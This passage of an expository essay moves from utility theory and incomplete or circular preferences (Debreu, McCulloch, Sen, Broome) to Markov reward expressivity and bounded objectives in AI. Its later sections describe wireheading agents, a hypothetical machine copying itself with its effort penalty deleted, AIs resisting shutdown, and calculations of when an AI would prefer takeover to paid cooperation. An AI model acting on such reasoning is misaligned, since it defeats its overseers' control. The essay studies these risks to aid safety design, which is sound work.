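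Both examples violate continuity, the condition that if one option is better than another, options close enough to the first are also better than the second. The woman prefers six units to four, but four to 6.001. Debreu showed that a function can always represent complete, transitive and continuous preferences over ordinary bundles of goods.

Preferences need not be continuous for a function to represent them. For example, a function that is 1 at exactly five units and 0 elsewhere represents preferences that jump. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives Debreu's exact condition for a function to represent a complete and transitive ranking. There must be a list of options, possibly endless, such that whenever *y* is better than *x*, some option on the list is at least as good as *x* and no better than *y*. This is always true if all the options fit on one such list.

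Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that a finance textbook by Fama and Miller wrongly treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist. These conditions are not sufficient even for a single good.

Still, failures of continuity do little to help Bateson. If the woman's calcium comes in whole tablets, she ranks the amounts 5, 6, 4, 7, 3 and so on, and scores of 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 represent that ranking. No animal can tell 6 units from 6.000001, so no experiment could show that an animal had preferences of this kind. Utilities also need not be ordinary numbers. Rizza describes utility functions for the lexicographic ordering of the plane that use a larger number system, and someone who maximizes one of those is surely still maximizing.

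Strict priority is also an implausible description of animals. An animal that put survival before everything else would never take any extra risk for a better meal, but foraging animals often take such risks. More likely, oxygen takes priority only while it is scarce.

### Calcium will not replace vitamins

Bateson called the mammalian value scale complex partly because one good cannot replace another. This rules out one common kind of objective, a weighted sum of the amounts of each good. Suppose an animal needs both calcium and vitamins and can have one of three packages.

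| Calcium, vitamins | Sum of the amounts | Smaller of the two | Sum of two curves, 10*x* − *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 1.9, 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 30.8 |

The balanced package is the only one that supplies both calcium and vitamins, but it doesn't score highest under any weighting. If calcium has a weight of *w* and vitamins a weight of 1 − *w*, the two lopsided packages score 4*w* and 4(1 − *w*), and the balanced one scores 1.9. One of the weights is at least a half, so one of the lopsided packages scores at least 2, which is more than 1.9.

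A function that returns the smaller of the two amounts picks the balanced package. The sum of two curves like the one used earlier for calcium also picks it, because each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

These two functions differ on whether one nutrient can make up for another. If the score is the sum of the curves, a meal with five units of calcium and no vitamins scores 25, while a meal with one unit of each scores only 18, so plenty of calcium makes up for a total lack of vitamins. If the score is the smaller amount, the same meals score 0 and 1. An animal that chose the meager but balanced meal would be behaving as Bateson said, and it would still be maximizing a function.

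The classical axioms of rational choice require only that people can compare every pair of options, and do so consistently. As *Marginal Utility Matters* observes, the axioms don't require anyone to be able to state a rate of exchange, such as how much calcium would make up for losing a little of a vitamin, although economists often describe preferences this way. Bateson was right that calcium will not replace vitamins, but this doesn't support his word "nonmaximizing".

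### Preferences that go in a circle

Bateson's doubt about whether mammalian preference is always transitive is more fundamental. He named no source for it, but he may have been thinking of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences that Bateson attended.

McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, pictured every purposive act as a closed circuit that passes through the nervous system. To choose one act over another, an animal needs a connection that lets one circuit inhibit the other. If *A*'s circuit inhibits those of *B* and *C*, and *B*'s inhibits *C*'s, the network can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. McCulloch called this a hierarchy of values.

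McCulloch then let *A* inhibit *B*, *B* inhibit *C*, and *C* inhibit *A*. This network needs only six neurons. Two of its lines must cross when it is drawn on paper, though it would fit on the surface of a doughnut without a crossing. An animal with this wiring chooses *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*, and McCulloch called its values a heterarchy. Arbib writes in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning of the word was rule by an alien, but that cyberneticians adopted it for structures that are not hierarchical, though someone might expect them to be.

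An animal with circular preferences has no common scale for its values, for the same reason that no function fits Mongin's cycle. McCulloch concluded that a single such case is enough to show that values have no common scale, but one animal's cycle doesn't show that others lack a scale. He wrote that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had produced such cycles, without describing any of them. He himself showed that a very simple brain could produce one. He was also right that no theory based on a scale of values could predict what an animal with this brain would do, although anyone who knew its wiring could predict each choice between two acts.

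An animal with several needs can have preferences that form a cycle, for example if it compares meals two at a time and takes whichever is better on at least two of three nutrients.

| Meal | Calcium | Vitamins | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *B* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *C* | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Meal *A* beats meal *B* on calcium and vitamins, *B* beats *C* on calcium and protein, and *C* beats *A* on vitamins and protein. An animal that chose whichever meal was better on more nutrients would therefore prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth in roughly this pattern, and 17 of them had circular preferences. Bateson's remark about transitivity may therefore be connected to his remark that the value system is "multidimensional", though having many dimensions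 doesn't make a cycle inevitable. For example, an animal that maximized its scarcest nutrient would rank these three meals equally.

Some evidence suggests that birds make intransitive choices. Thomas Waite reported in 2001 that gray jays preferred one raisin a short way into a tube to two raisins further in, and preferred two to three that were further in still, but did not prefer the one raisin to the three. Even a reliable result would not settle whether the birds lacked an objective. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in a 2007 model that an animal that maximizes its fitness can violate transitivity, because the best choice now depends on what else it can expect to find later. Its choices among meals can therefore be inconsistent even though it consistently pursues fitness.

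Many philosophers and economists think that circular preferences are irrational because people who have them can be exploited. Someone who has *C* would pay a coin to exchange it for *B*, another to exchange *B* for *A*, and a third to exchange *A* for *C*. She would then have *C* again and three fewer coins. This is a reason to avoid such preferences when there are traders who could exploit them, but it doesn't show that nobody has them.

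Jitendranath argues that they need not leave a person without guidance either. Someone choosing among all three options can treat them as tied and pick any. A function that gave all three the same score would match that choice, but it would wrongly treat any two of them as tied, when she is not indifferent between *A* and *B*, for example.

Some philosophers think that the relation "better than" can be circular. In an example from Larry Temkin that Jitendranath discusses, life *A* contains two years of excruciating torture, life *B* four years of slightly milder pain, life *C* eight years of still milder pain, and so on to life *Z*, with millions of years of something like a hangnail. Temkin thinks most people would judge each life better than the next, yet he finds it clear that *Z* is better than *A*. The philosopher John Broome replies that nobody can imagine a hangnail lasting millions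 of years, so our intuitions about *Z* are unreliable. Anyone who wants to represent goodness with a single function has to reject at least one of these judgments, and Broome's reply gives a reason to reject the judgment that *Z* is better than *A*.

### Sen's optimal and maximal options

Completeness can fail even when a person's judgments are all consistent. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man called Ashraf who learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. He can prevent only one. After reasoning as far as he can, he cannot say that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse.

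If saving Nineveh were exactly as good as saving a thousand people, then saving 1,001 people would be better than saving Nineveh. But one more life might not settle the matter for Ashraf, so he isn't simply indifferent. No single function can represent his values, because it would have to give Nineveh a number higher than, lower than or equal to the number for a thousand lives.

Sen describes such cases with the same two words as Bateson but means something different by them. Bateson's optimum is an amount of some variable. For Sen, an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Saving the city and saving the people are both maximal for Ashraf, and neither is optimal.

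Ashraf can still choose sensibly by carrying out either rescue, since either is better than letting both atrocities go ahead. Sen reads the fable of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks, in the same way. One stack was probably larger, but the ass couldn't tell which, and it died because it insisted on finding the best. Sen calls the incompleteness in its ranking tentative, because a closer look might have removed it. He calls incompleteness assertive if it remains after all the reasoning anyone can do.

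He also warns against confusing unrankable options with options that have no common unit of measurement. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no difficulty choosing between them. An animal can likewise need calcium and vitamins in completely different ways and still rank every combination of the two.

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen proved that maximal choice can always be represented as optimal choice. As Jitendranath explains, the method is to treat every unranked pair as tied, which makes the maximal options optimal under the new ranking.

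This rescues less of the standard objection than it might seem to. Apply the method to Ashraf, and Nineveh is tied with saving 1,000 people and also with saving 1,001. But saving 1,001 is still better than saving 1,000. A function would need

V(1,000) = V(Nineveh) = V(1,001) > V(1,000)

which is impossible. The completed ranking has a best option for every choice Ashraf could face among these three, but no single set of scores reproduces it. It also describes him as judging two things equal when he declined to do so.

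Someone who wants a function could instead fill the gaps arbitrarily, scoring Nineveh 3, saving 1,001 people 2, and saving 1,000 people 1. Whoever maximizes this function will always choose something Sen would allow. But Ashraf's values allowed him to save either the city or the people, whereas maximizing this function requires him to save the city. Maximizing another function that fits his judgments equally well would require him to save the people.

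Sen showed that the conversion does not always work in reverse. If two options are unranked, someone who will accept only an optimal option chooses neither. But at least one of any two options is always maximal, so no ranking makes the ass's failure to choose a case of maximal choice.

Jitendranath doubts that being maximal is enough to justify a choice. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. If neither child's survival is better than the other's, both options are maximal. Sen's view then implies that either choice is rationally justified, which Jitendranath finds counterintuitive.

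He supports the point with a principle. Suppose a person has a justified choice from a set of options, and also has one between whatever she would pick from that set and a new option. Then she still has a justified choice when the new option is added to the set. Every pair of options includes at least one that is maximal, so if being maximal is enough to justify a choice, no choice between two options is hard, meaning that it has no justified answer. By the principle, adding more options one at a time never produces a hard choice, however many we add. So anyone who accepts the principle and thinks that hard choices exist has to reject Sen's view.

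Sen could answer that a choice can be permissible and still terrible, so Sophie's agony doesn't show that she lacks a permissible option. The dispute is then about what a justification has to provide. Neither side thinks that Sophie has a hidden function that determines what she should do.

Jitendranath also describes a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi. It lets a person hold several functions at once, along with every weighted mixture of them, and choose any option that ranks first on at least one of these functions or mixtures. This is stricter than Sen's rule. Suppose one function measures calcium and another measures vitamins. Sen's rule permits the package with 1.9 of each, which is maximal because neither of the other packages is better on both counts. Levi's rule excludes it because no weighting of the two functions ranks it first.

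### When a longer list makes ranking harder

An incomplete preference is easy to confuse with an incomplete objective. The farmer who ignored the lake had an incomplete objective. He could rank any two amounts of fertilizer, and he could fix his objective by including the fishing. Ashraf's preference is incomplete even though he knows what is at stake in both places and cares about all of it.

Making an objective more complete can leave someone unable to rank options he could rank before. If Ashraf cared only about human lives, he could rank his two options immediately. He cannot rank them because he also counts the city, so he already has the more complete objective that someone might advise him to adopt.

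This affects what Bateson could mean by a "multidimensional and nonmaximizing" value system. If its dimensions combine into one ranking, as calcium and vitamins can, the system is complicated but still gives its owner something to maximize. If they leave some options unranked, its owner has no function to maximize, and the standard objection fails for those options. Bateson gave no example of unranked options. Amounts of calcium aren't an example, because the best amount is better than every other amount.

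It is also hard to tell from behavior whether a preference is incomplete. Ashraf has to do something, and whatever he does, an observer can record a preference for it. Repeating the choice with small changes would help. If he sometimes saved the city and sometimes the people, and one extra life didn't settle the choice, that would be some evidence of a gap in his preferences, although people who are nearly indifferent or just careless might behave the same way. Broome has argued that many apparent gaps are really vagueness in the word "better", just as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On his view there would still be no single function, because several would be equally acceptable ways of making the word precise.

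### Choices that depend on the menu

A person can also rank every option on every occasion and still have no fixed function, if the ranking changes with the options available. The guest who wouldn't take the last apple was one example, and Sen gave another in a 1993 article, about someone who likes cake but doesn't want to seem greedy. Suppose the slices weigh 100, 120 and 150 grams, and she takes the 120-gram slice. If the host had removed the 150-gram slice before she chose, she would have taken the 100-gram slice. A function of weight alone would need V(120) to be greater than V(100) in the first case and less in the second.

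In another of his cases, a man accepts an invitation to tea from somebody he barely knows, but goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but he has learned something about his host from the offer. The menu changes what he believes, whereas the cake eater cares about the menu itself, because it determines what taking a particular slice means.

A defender of maximization can redescribe the options in both cases. For the cake eater, the objective could be the weight of the slice in grams, minus 1,000 if it is the largest on the plate. This is a fixed function of the new descriptions, and it predicts her choices from plates she has never seen. For the man at tea, the options become "tea with someone who probably doesn't use cocaine" and "tea with someone who does".

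Unrestricted redescription would fit any behavior, so Broome looked for a limit to it. His 1991 book *Weighing Goods* discusses Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

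Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defense succeeds if cowardice gives him a reason to care which trip he turned down. If it doesn't, staying home is a single option and his preferences are circular. By the same rule, taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several, because taking the last one is rude. Eating stew on the ninth of March is no different from eating it on the tenth, unless something about the date matters.

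Under this rule, nobody can decide whether Maurice is maximizing a function without first deciding what it is rational for him to care about, so the function no longer comes from his preferences alone. The function also covers comparisons he can never face, such as between staying at home having refused the mountains and staying at home having refused Rome. None of his choices could reveal how he ranks those two outcomes.

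### What a reward can express

Computer scientists have reached similar results about reinforcement learning, where a designer specifies a task through the rewards an agent gets after each step. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present situation and the agent's action, not on how the agent got there. Many researchers have assumed that a Markov reward can express any goal.

David Abel and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2021 paper, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward". They considered designers who specify what they want by listing acceptable ways of behaving, ranking ways of behaving, or ranking the histories that might result. For each method, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient procedures that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

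Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its designer doesn't mind which way it turns, as long as it turns the same way both times. Let the rewards for left and right be *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second.

| Turns | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | *a* + *c* | Yes |
| Right, right | *b* + *d* | Yes |
| Left, right | *a* + *d* | No |
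| Right, left | *b* + *c* | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable routes score higher than both unacceptable ones. The designer can still rank the four routes with a function that is 1 for the acceptable ones and 0 for the others. A Markov reward can't represent that function because it scores a route by adding up separate amounts, which is also why no weighted sum could pick the balanced diet.

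Redescription solves the problem here too. If the robot remembers its first turn, "the second room after a left turn" becomes a separate situation, and the designer can reward turning left there. The agent that Ávila Pires and colleagues trained to finish *Pong* with a chosen score needed a running total of its gains for a similar reason.

In "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the assumption requires. They treated a goal as a set of preferences over histories and gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for representing such preferences by expected value: completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and independence. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them.

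Their fifth condition concerns time. Take two possible futures, and put the same first step in front of both. The difference in value between them must then be multiplied by a factor γ that may depend on that step but not on the futures. If an empty future is worth 0, it follows that a history consisting of step *t* and then future *h* is worth

V(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × V(*h*)

where *r*(*t*) is the value of the step alone. This is the familiar total of rewards, with later ones discounted. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet the five conditions if, and only if, a Markov reward expresses them in this way.

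A goal can meet the first four conditions and fail the fifth. Suppose an animal's keeper judges each history by the animal's lowest water level, and each gamble by the average of that number. If the level is 4 today, it does not matter to him whether the lowest later level is 5 or 6, because today's is lower than both. But if the lowest later level is 1 or 2, the difference counts in full. The factor would have to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, although today is the same in both. The keeper has an objective function, but no reward that depends only on the present day can express it. Adding the lowest level so far to each day's description would fix this, because a penalty could then apply whenever the level reached a new low.

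This remedy is harder to apply to some tasks because they depend on what an agent *could* do as well as what it does. In a 2023 paper on the limitations of Markov rewards, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate consider requirements of this kind, such as always being able to return to the starting point. Two robots might follow the same path, one with an open door behind it and the other with a locked one. Their movements would be identical, but only the first would meet the requirement. A designer could add the state of the door to the description, but in a more complicated building she would have to work out for every situation whether the robot could get back, which is much of the task she wanted it to solve.

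Skalse and Abate also examined tasks with several objectives. They found that a single Markov reward can replace separate ones only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of their totals. Maximizing the smaller of two totals is therefore a clear aim, and a function can measure it, but in general no single Markov reward can be used to train an agent to pursue it.

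## Bounded objectives in artificial agents

Writers on AI safety often illustrate the danger of maximizing with an imaginary machine that takes everyone else's resources to make as many paperclips as it can. An obvious remedy is to give the machine a target, such as 100 paperclips. Its objective function could then be −(*n* − 100)², where *n* is the number of paperclips it makes. This function is bounded above, meaning that its value cannot exceed some fixed number, here 0. A 101st paperclip would lower the score, so the machine has no reason to make it, but this does not settle whether the machine stops acting once it has made 100.

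### The case for giving machines targets

Roland Pihlakas, who designs safety tests for AI, argued in January 2025 that machines should pursue homeostatic goals, which have a target or a target range, as an animal's needs do. He thinks such goals differ in kind from ordinary ones because too much of the thing harms the objective itself as well as the machine's other aims. A machine with such a goal therefore has a reason to stop even if it has no other aims. The farmer who counted only his crop had no such reason to stop spreading fertilizer, because the harm was to the lake.

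Pihlakas wants machines to have many such targets, and suggests adding up the squared errors, so that two errors of 5 units together count half as much as one error of 10. The machine therefore gains more by working on the variable furthest from its target than by perfecting another. He expects it to rest when all its variables are close enough to their targets, and to resist interruption less than a machine that could always gain by continuing. For things without a natural target, such as money, he recommends diminishing returns.

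An objective that penalizes squared error is bounded above but, as Pihlakas notes, not below. A one-in-a-million chance of missing a target by 10,000 units carries an expected penalty of 100, the same as missing it by 10 for certain. A machine with this objective could have a strong reason to guard against very unlikely failures. It could also have a reason to resist being switched off, if its variables would drift far from their targets once it stopped correcting them.

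### Making sure of a hundred paperclips

A reader replied to Pihlakas by describing a machine whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, apart from a slight penalty for every thought and action. The penalty stops it from building a fortress around the bin to make the count slightly more secure. But the machine could, with little effort, copy its own program, delete the penalty from the copy, and let the copy work on the problem forever.

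In an invented example, the machine scores 1 if the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. At first there is a 0.1 chance that the count is wrong. Each check divides that chance by ten but takes 0.001 off the score for effort. Before that deduction, the first check adds 0.09 to the expected score and the second adds 0.009. A third would add only 0.0009, less than the deduction, so the machine stops after two. Without the deduction, it would never stop, because every check would raise the expected score.

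After two checks there is still a 0.001 chance of an error. Suppose building a tireless copy would lower the machine's score by 0.0005. The copy would remove almost all of the remaining risk, so the lazy machine does better by building it, even though this starts an unlimited effort.

The argument goes back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting and inspecting them, and build ever more computers to help. Allowing a range of acceptable numbers doesn't solve this, since the AI can still try to become more certain that the number is in the range. There is a best number of paperclips, but a higher probability of having that number is always better, just as Bateson's umpire wanted the chance of survival to be as high as possible.

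Bostrom also considered an AI that would settle for a 95% chance of success. It wouldn't need to keep checking, but he warned that its objective wouldn't stop it from choosing an extreme plan, because such a plan would also meet the threshold.

Pihlakas agrees that a machine might build a tireless helper, but he doesn't think it could do so without drawbacks. He thinks a machine should be responsible for whatever its helpers do, and that a powerful machine should never have a single objective. Building walls uses resources and may push other variables away from their targets, and each extra wall adds less protection than the last. He adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the machine doesn't need to keep the number at 100 afterward. He considers homeostatic goals necessary but not sufficient for safety.

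His answer works in the example. If the machine loses 0.001 for each of the copy's checks as well as its own, even the copy's first check loses more than it gains, and the machine won't build the copy. But this penalty is what limits the checking, since the target only removes the reason to make too many paperclips. The machine still has a reason to keep checking unless somebody has counted the drawbacks of checking, including those for other people, so the problem of omitted effects recurs.

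The reply also assumes that a lazy machine would act on every small advantage it could find. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* accepts that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but questions the general view behind this assumption, that they must turn into strict maximizers. A machine too lazy to check a third time might also be too lazy to think of the copy.

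### Needs that an agent can reset

Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it is good at maximizing. Learning systems are often not good at it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested how they behave when their reward is bounded. A simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and the sooner it got there, the more it earned.

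The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew slowly and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the agent earned a reward whenever its drive fell. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. Because the middle terms cancel, as they did for the hungry animal, the agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in any attempt, however often it relieved them.

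Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero, like a pill that ends hunger without supplying food. Taking such a shortcut to the reward is called wireheading. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably reached the goal, compared with 2 of 80 when the action was available. In a second task, with a locked door and a ball, the figures were 20 of 20 without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

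Agents could earn more reward by solving the door task than by giving up on it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.69 to 0.72, so they failed to learn how to maximize their bounded objective, which required solving the task.

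Their behavior was not bounded in any useful sense either. In one setting, the typical agent reset its needs 173 times per attempt, although the best strategy took only one or two resets. Its needs grew back after each reset, so resetting again always brought a little more relief. The agents' choices stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six.

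Metoyer also charged the agent for each reset, in a setting where all 20 agents without the action had solved the task.

| Price of a reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Free | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

He had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1. Agents trained on the goal alone, with no needs, succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. The needs therefore helped when the agent could relieve them only by acting in the world, and hurt when it could reset them without penalty.

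Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random will press the reset button about once every seven steps, which earns it nearly all the relief available. These frequent small rewards may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. He didn't test this explanation. He used only one learning method, with nearly the same settings throughout, so another method might do better.

Agents without the reset action could fail in a different way. When their needs grew quickly, many repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved one need but left the other two near their maximum. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at one fast growth rate and in none at the two slowest. These agents did worse than ones that went to the goal.

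These failures count against the idea that a learner won't exploit a reward if the most it can gain is small. They don't show that an agent with a bounded objective will seize resources or resist control, because the agents in these experiments could do neither.

### Language models with a target to keep

Pihlakas tested his concern on language models with Kuriakose in *BioBlue* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a series of simple tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. In the homeostatic tasks, a variable had a target of 100 and drifted up or down at random. At each step the model chose how much to consume, which raised the variable. If the variable was too high, the model could only consume nothing and wait. The models saw their past actions. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that they also saw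 a reward that rose as the variable approached the target and fell as it went past.

With one variable, both models mostly kept it near the target. With two independent variables, they often kept both near their targets for a while, then let one grow out of control. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini ended with one variable 10,978 units above its target of 100 and the other only 3 units off. Pihlakas and colleagues report that once a model started behaving like this, it usually didn't recover.

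In another task, neither variable had a target, but each extra unit brought less reward than the last. The model could consume ten units per step and would get the most reward by dividing them evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into one variable and finished 100 steps with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the two improved their results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

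Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble runaway maximizers. They offer several possible explanations, including that the models fall back on maximizing when uncertain, and that they continue patterns in their own recent actions. The worst runs fit the second explanation better. In the run that ended 10,978 units too high, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and with some interruptions reached 325 near the end. A maximizer would presumably have asked for far more at once. In another run, the variable was more than 200 units too high and the right amount to consume was zero at every step, but the model consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units in successive steps. Maximizing would not explain why the amounts decreased.

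Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall scores, and they chose their published examples to illustrate failures, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The two models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no published repeat of the tests on current models.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested whether language models could hold a temperature at a set point using a heater and a fan. When the instructions also penalized using the heater, the more capable models balanced the two aims. A mid-level Mistral model left the temperature constantly too low and tried to raise it with the fan, and the weakest models didn't understand either aim. More capable models are therefore probably better at holding a target, but this test doesn't show whether current models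 can keep several variables steady over a long run.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

Two proposals from 2026 use the shape of an AI's objective to make it safer while assuming that it still maximizes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar, or other unit of resources, is worth less to them than the last. Its main example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at

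*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This function always rises but never reaches 1, so it is bounded above and no amount of wealth is best. The AI chooses the option with the highest expected value of *u*, so it prefers a certain $40 (0.33) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (0.32).

Suppose the AI has goals its developers didn't intend, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it fails, it gets nothing. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the world's resources as the price of cooperation. For the AI above, even complete success is worth only 1, so attempting a takeover is worth 0.5. If it is certain that people will pay it, $70 is enough to make it cooperate. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance of payment, the necessary offer is

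0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. Forethought calculates that this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

The AI doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. With this function, an extra $100 multiplies the gap between *u* and 1 by the same factor, about 0.37, in every outcome, so the AI ranks its options in the same order. But an AI that is too risk-averse could prefer theft to a less certain offer. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success (an expected *u* of 0.63) than accept a 51% chance of $394 (0.51).

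Forethought acknowledges that the plan fails if an AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought expects this of extremely powerful AIs and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. The AI may also refuse useful instructions that slightly increase the risk of a catastrophe, because *u* has no lower bound. For example, *u* is about −22,000 at a debt of $1,000. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this attitude to risk with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

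The largest uncertainty is whether training on small gambles would affect an AI's attitude to taking over the world. Developers can't safely test this by offering it the choice. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in its first experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly to hypothetical gambles with enormous stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training could make models with 9 to 31 billion parameters avoid risk in situations unlike those they were trained on. It left open whether the models' preferences were coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation.

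More capable models already show some of this attitude. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. It rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from roughly zero to 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol.

That is far less aversion than Forethought has in mind. A model that gives up 15% treats a gamble worth $10 million on average as equal to $8.5 million for certain. With Forethought's function, an even chance of $20 million or nothing is worth about $69. Forethought also considers a much milder version, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, under which the same gamble is still worth only about $693,000.

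### Giving an AI what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers the possibility that training gives an AI an unintended desire that is easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Redwood compares such a desire to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure people can get food honestly. Developers could likewise give the AI the score it wants, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

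Redwood proposes to find the right payment by experiment. The scale runs from 0, which is what the AI gets if developers catch it misbehaving, to 1, which is the best cheap thing it could want. The right payment is one the AI considers about as good as a 99% chance of 1. If the AI is 90% confident that the developers will keep their word, cooperating is worth about 0.89, so it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%. An AI that expected only 0.2 from cooperating would try at any chance above 20%.

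Satisfying an AI's desires comes close to the curve that levels off, since the AI then has almost nothing left to gain. Redwood admits that this works only on desires that take few resources to satisfy. If an AI cared mostly about scores but also had a slight desire for power, satisfying its desire for scores might leave it free to pursue power. An AI vastly more powerful than people might take control anyway. The approach also requires the AI to reveal what it wants, and when Redwood offered Claude Opus 4.6 choices of this kind, the model generally denied having such preferences.

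The two proposals differ on whether a satisfied AI would still work hard. Redwood thinks it might become lazy, as people sometimes do, and suggests measuring this before using the method widely. More training might restore its effort but could also leave it dissatisfied with cheap payments. Forethought in effect replies that a flatter curve needn't mean less effort. The function *u* describes how the AI chooses between gambles, whereas rich people work less for an extra dollar because they dislike the work. Forethought thinks developers can probably train an AI that doesn't mind effort.

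Such an AI would be more useful, but the lazy machine stopped after two checks because it disliked effort. An AI that worked as hard for a tiny gain as for a large one might work without limit to make its payment slightly more certain.

### What the shape leaves open

The shape of an objective constrains an agent's choices. A machine that maximizes −(*n* − 100)² well won't make a 101st paperclip if it is sure of the count and nothing else depends on the extra one. With Forethought's function, no prize can make up for too low a chance of winning it. But the same function can lead to opposite choices when the AI's beliefs change. If the AI thinks the chance of payment is 49% instead of 51%, cooperation is worth less than 0.49 however much people offer, so it prefers the 50% chance of taking over.

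Penalties on actions matter in the same way, since penalizing resets changed what Metoyer's agents learned without changing their needs or the cap on relief. A designer who wants a machine to stop at the best amount therefore also has to find out what else it can do once it reaches that amount, what penalty each action carries, and whether training has taught it to pursue the objective.
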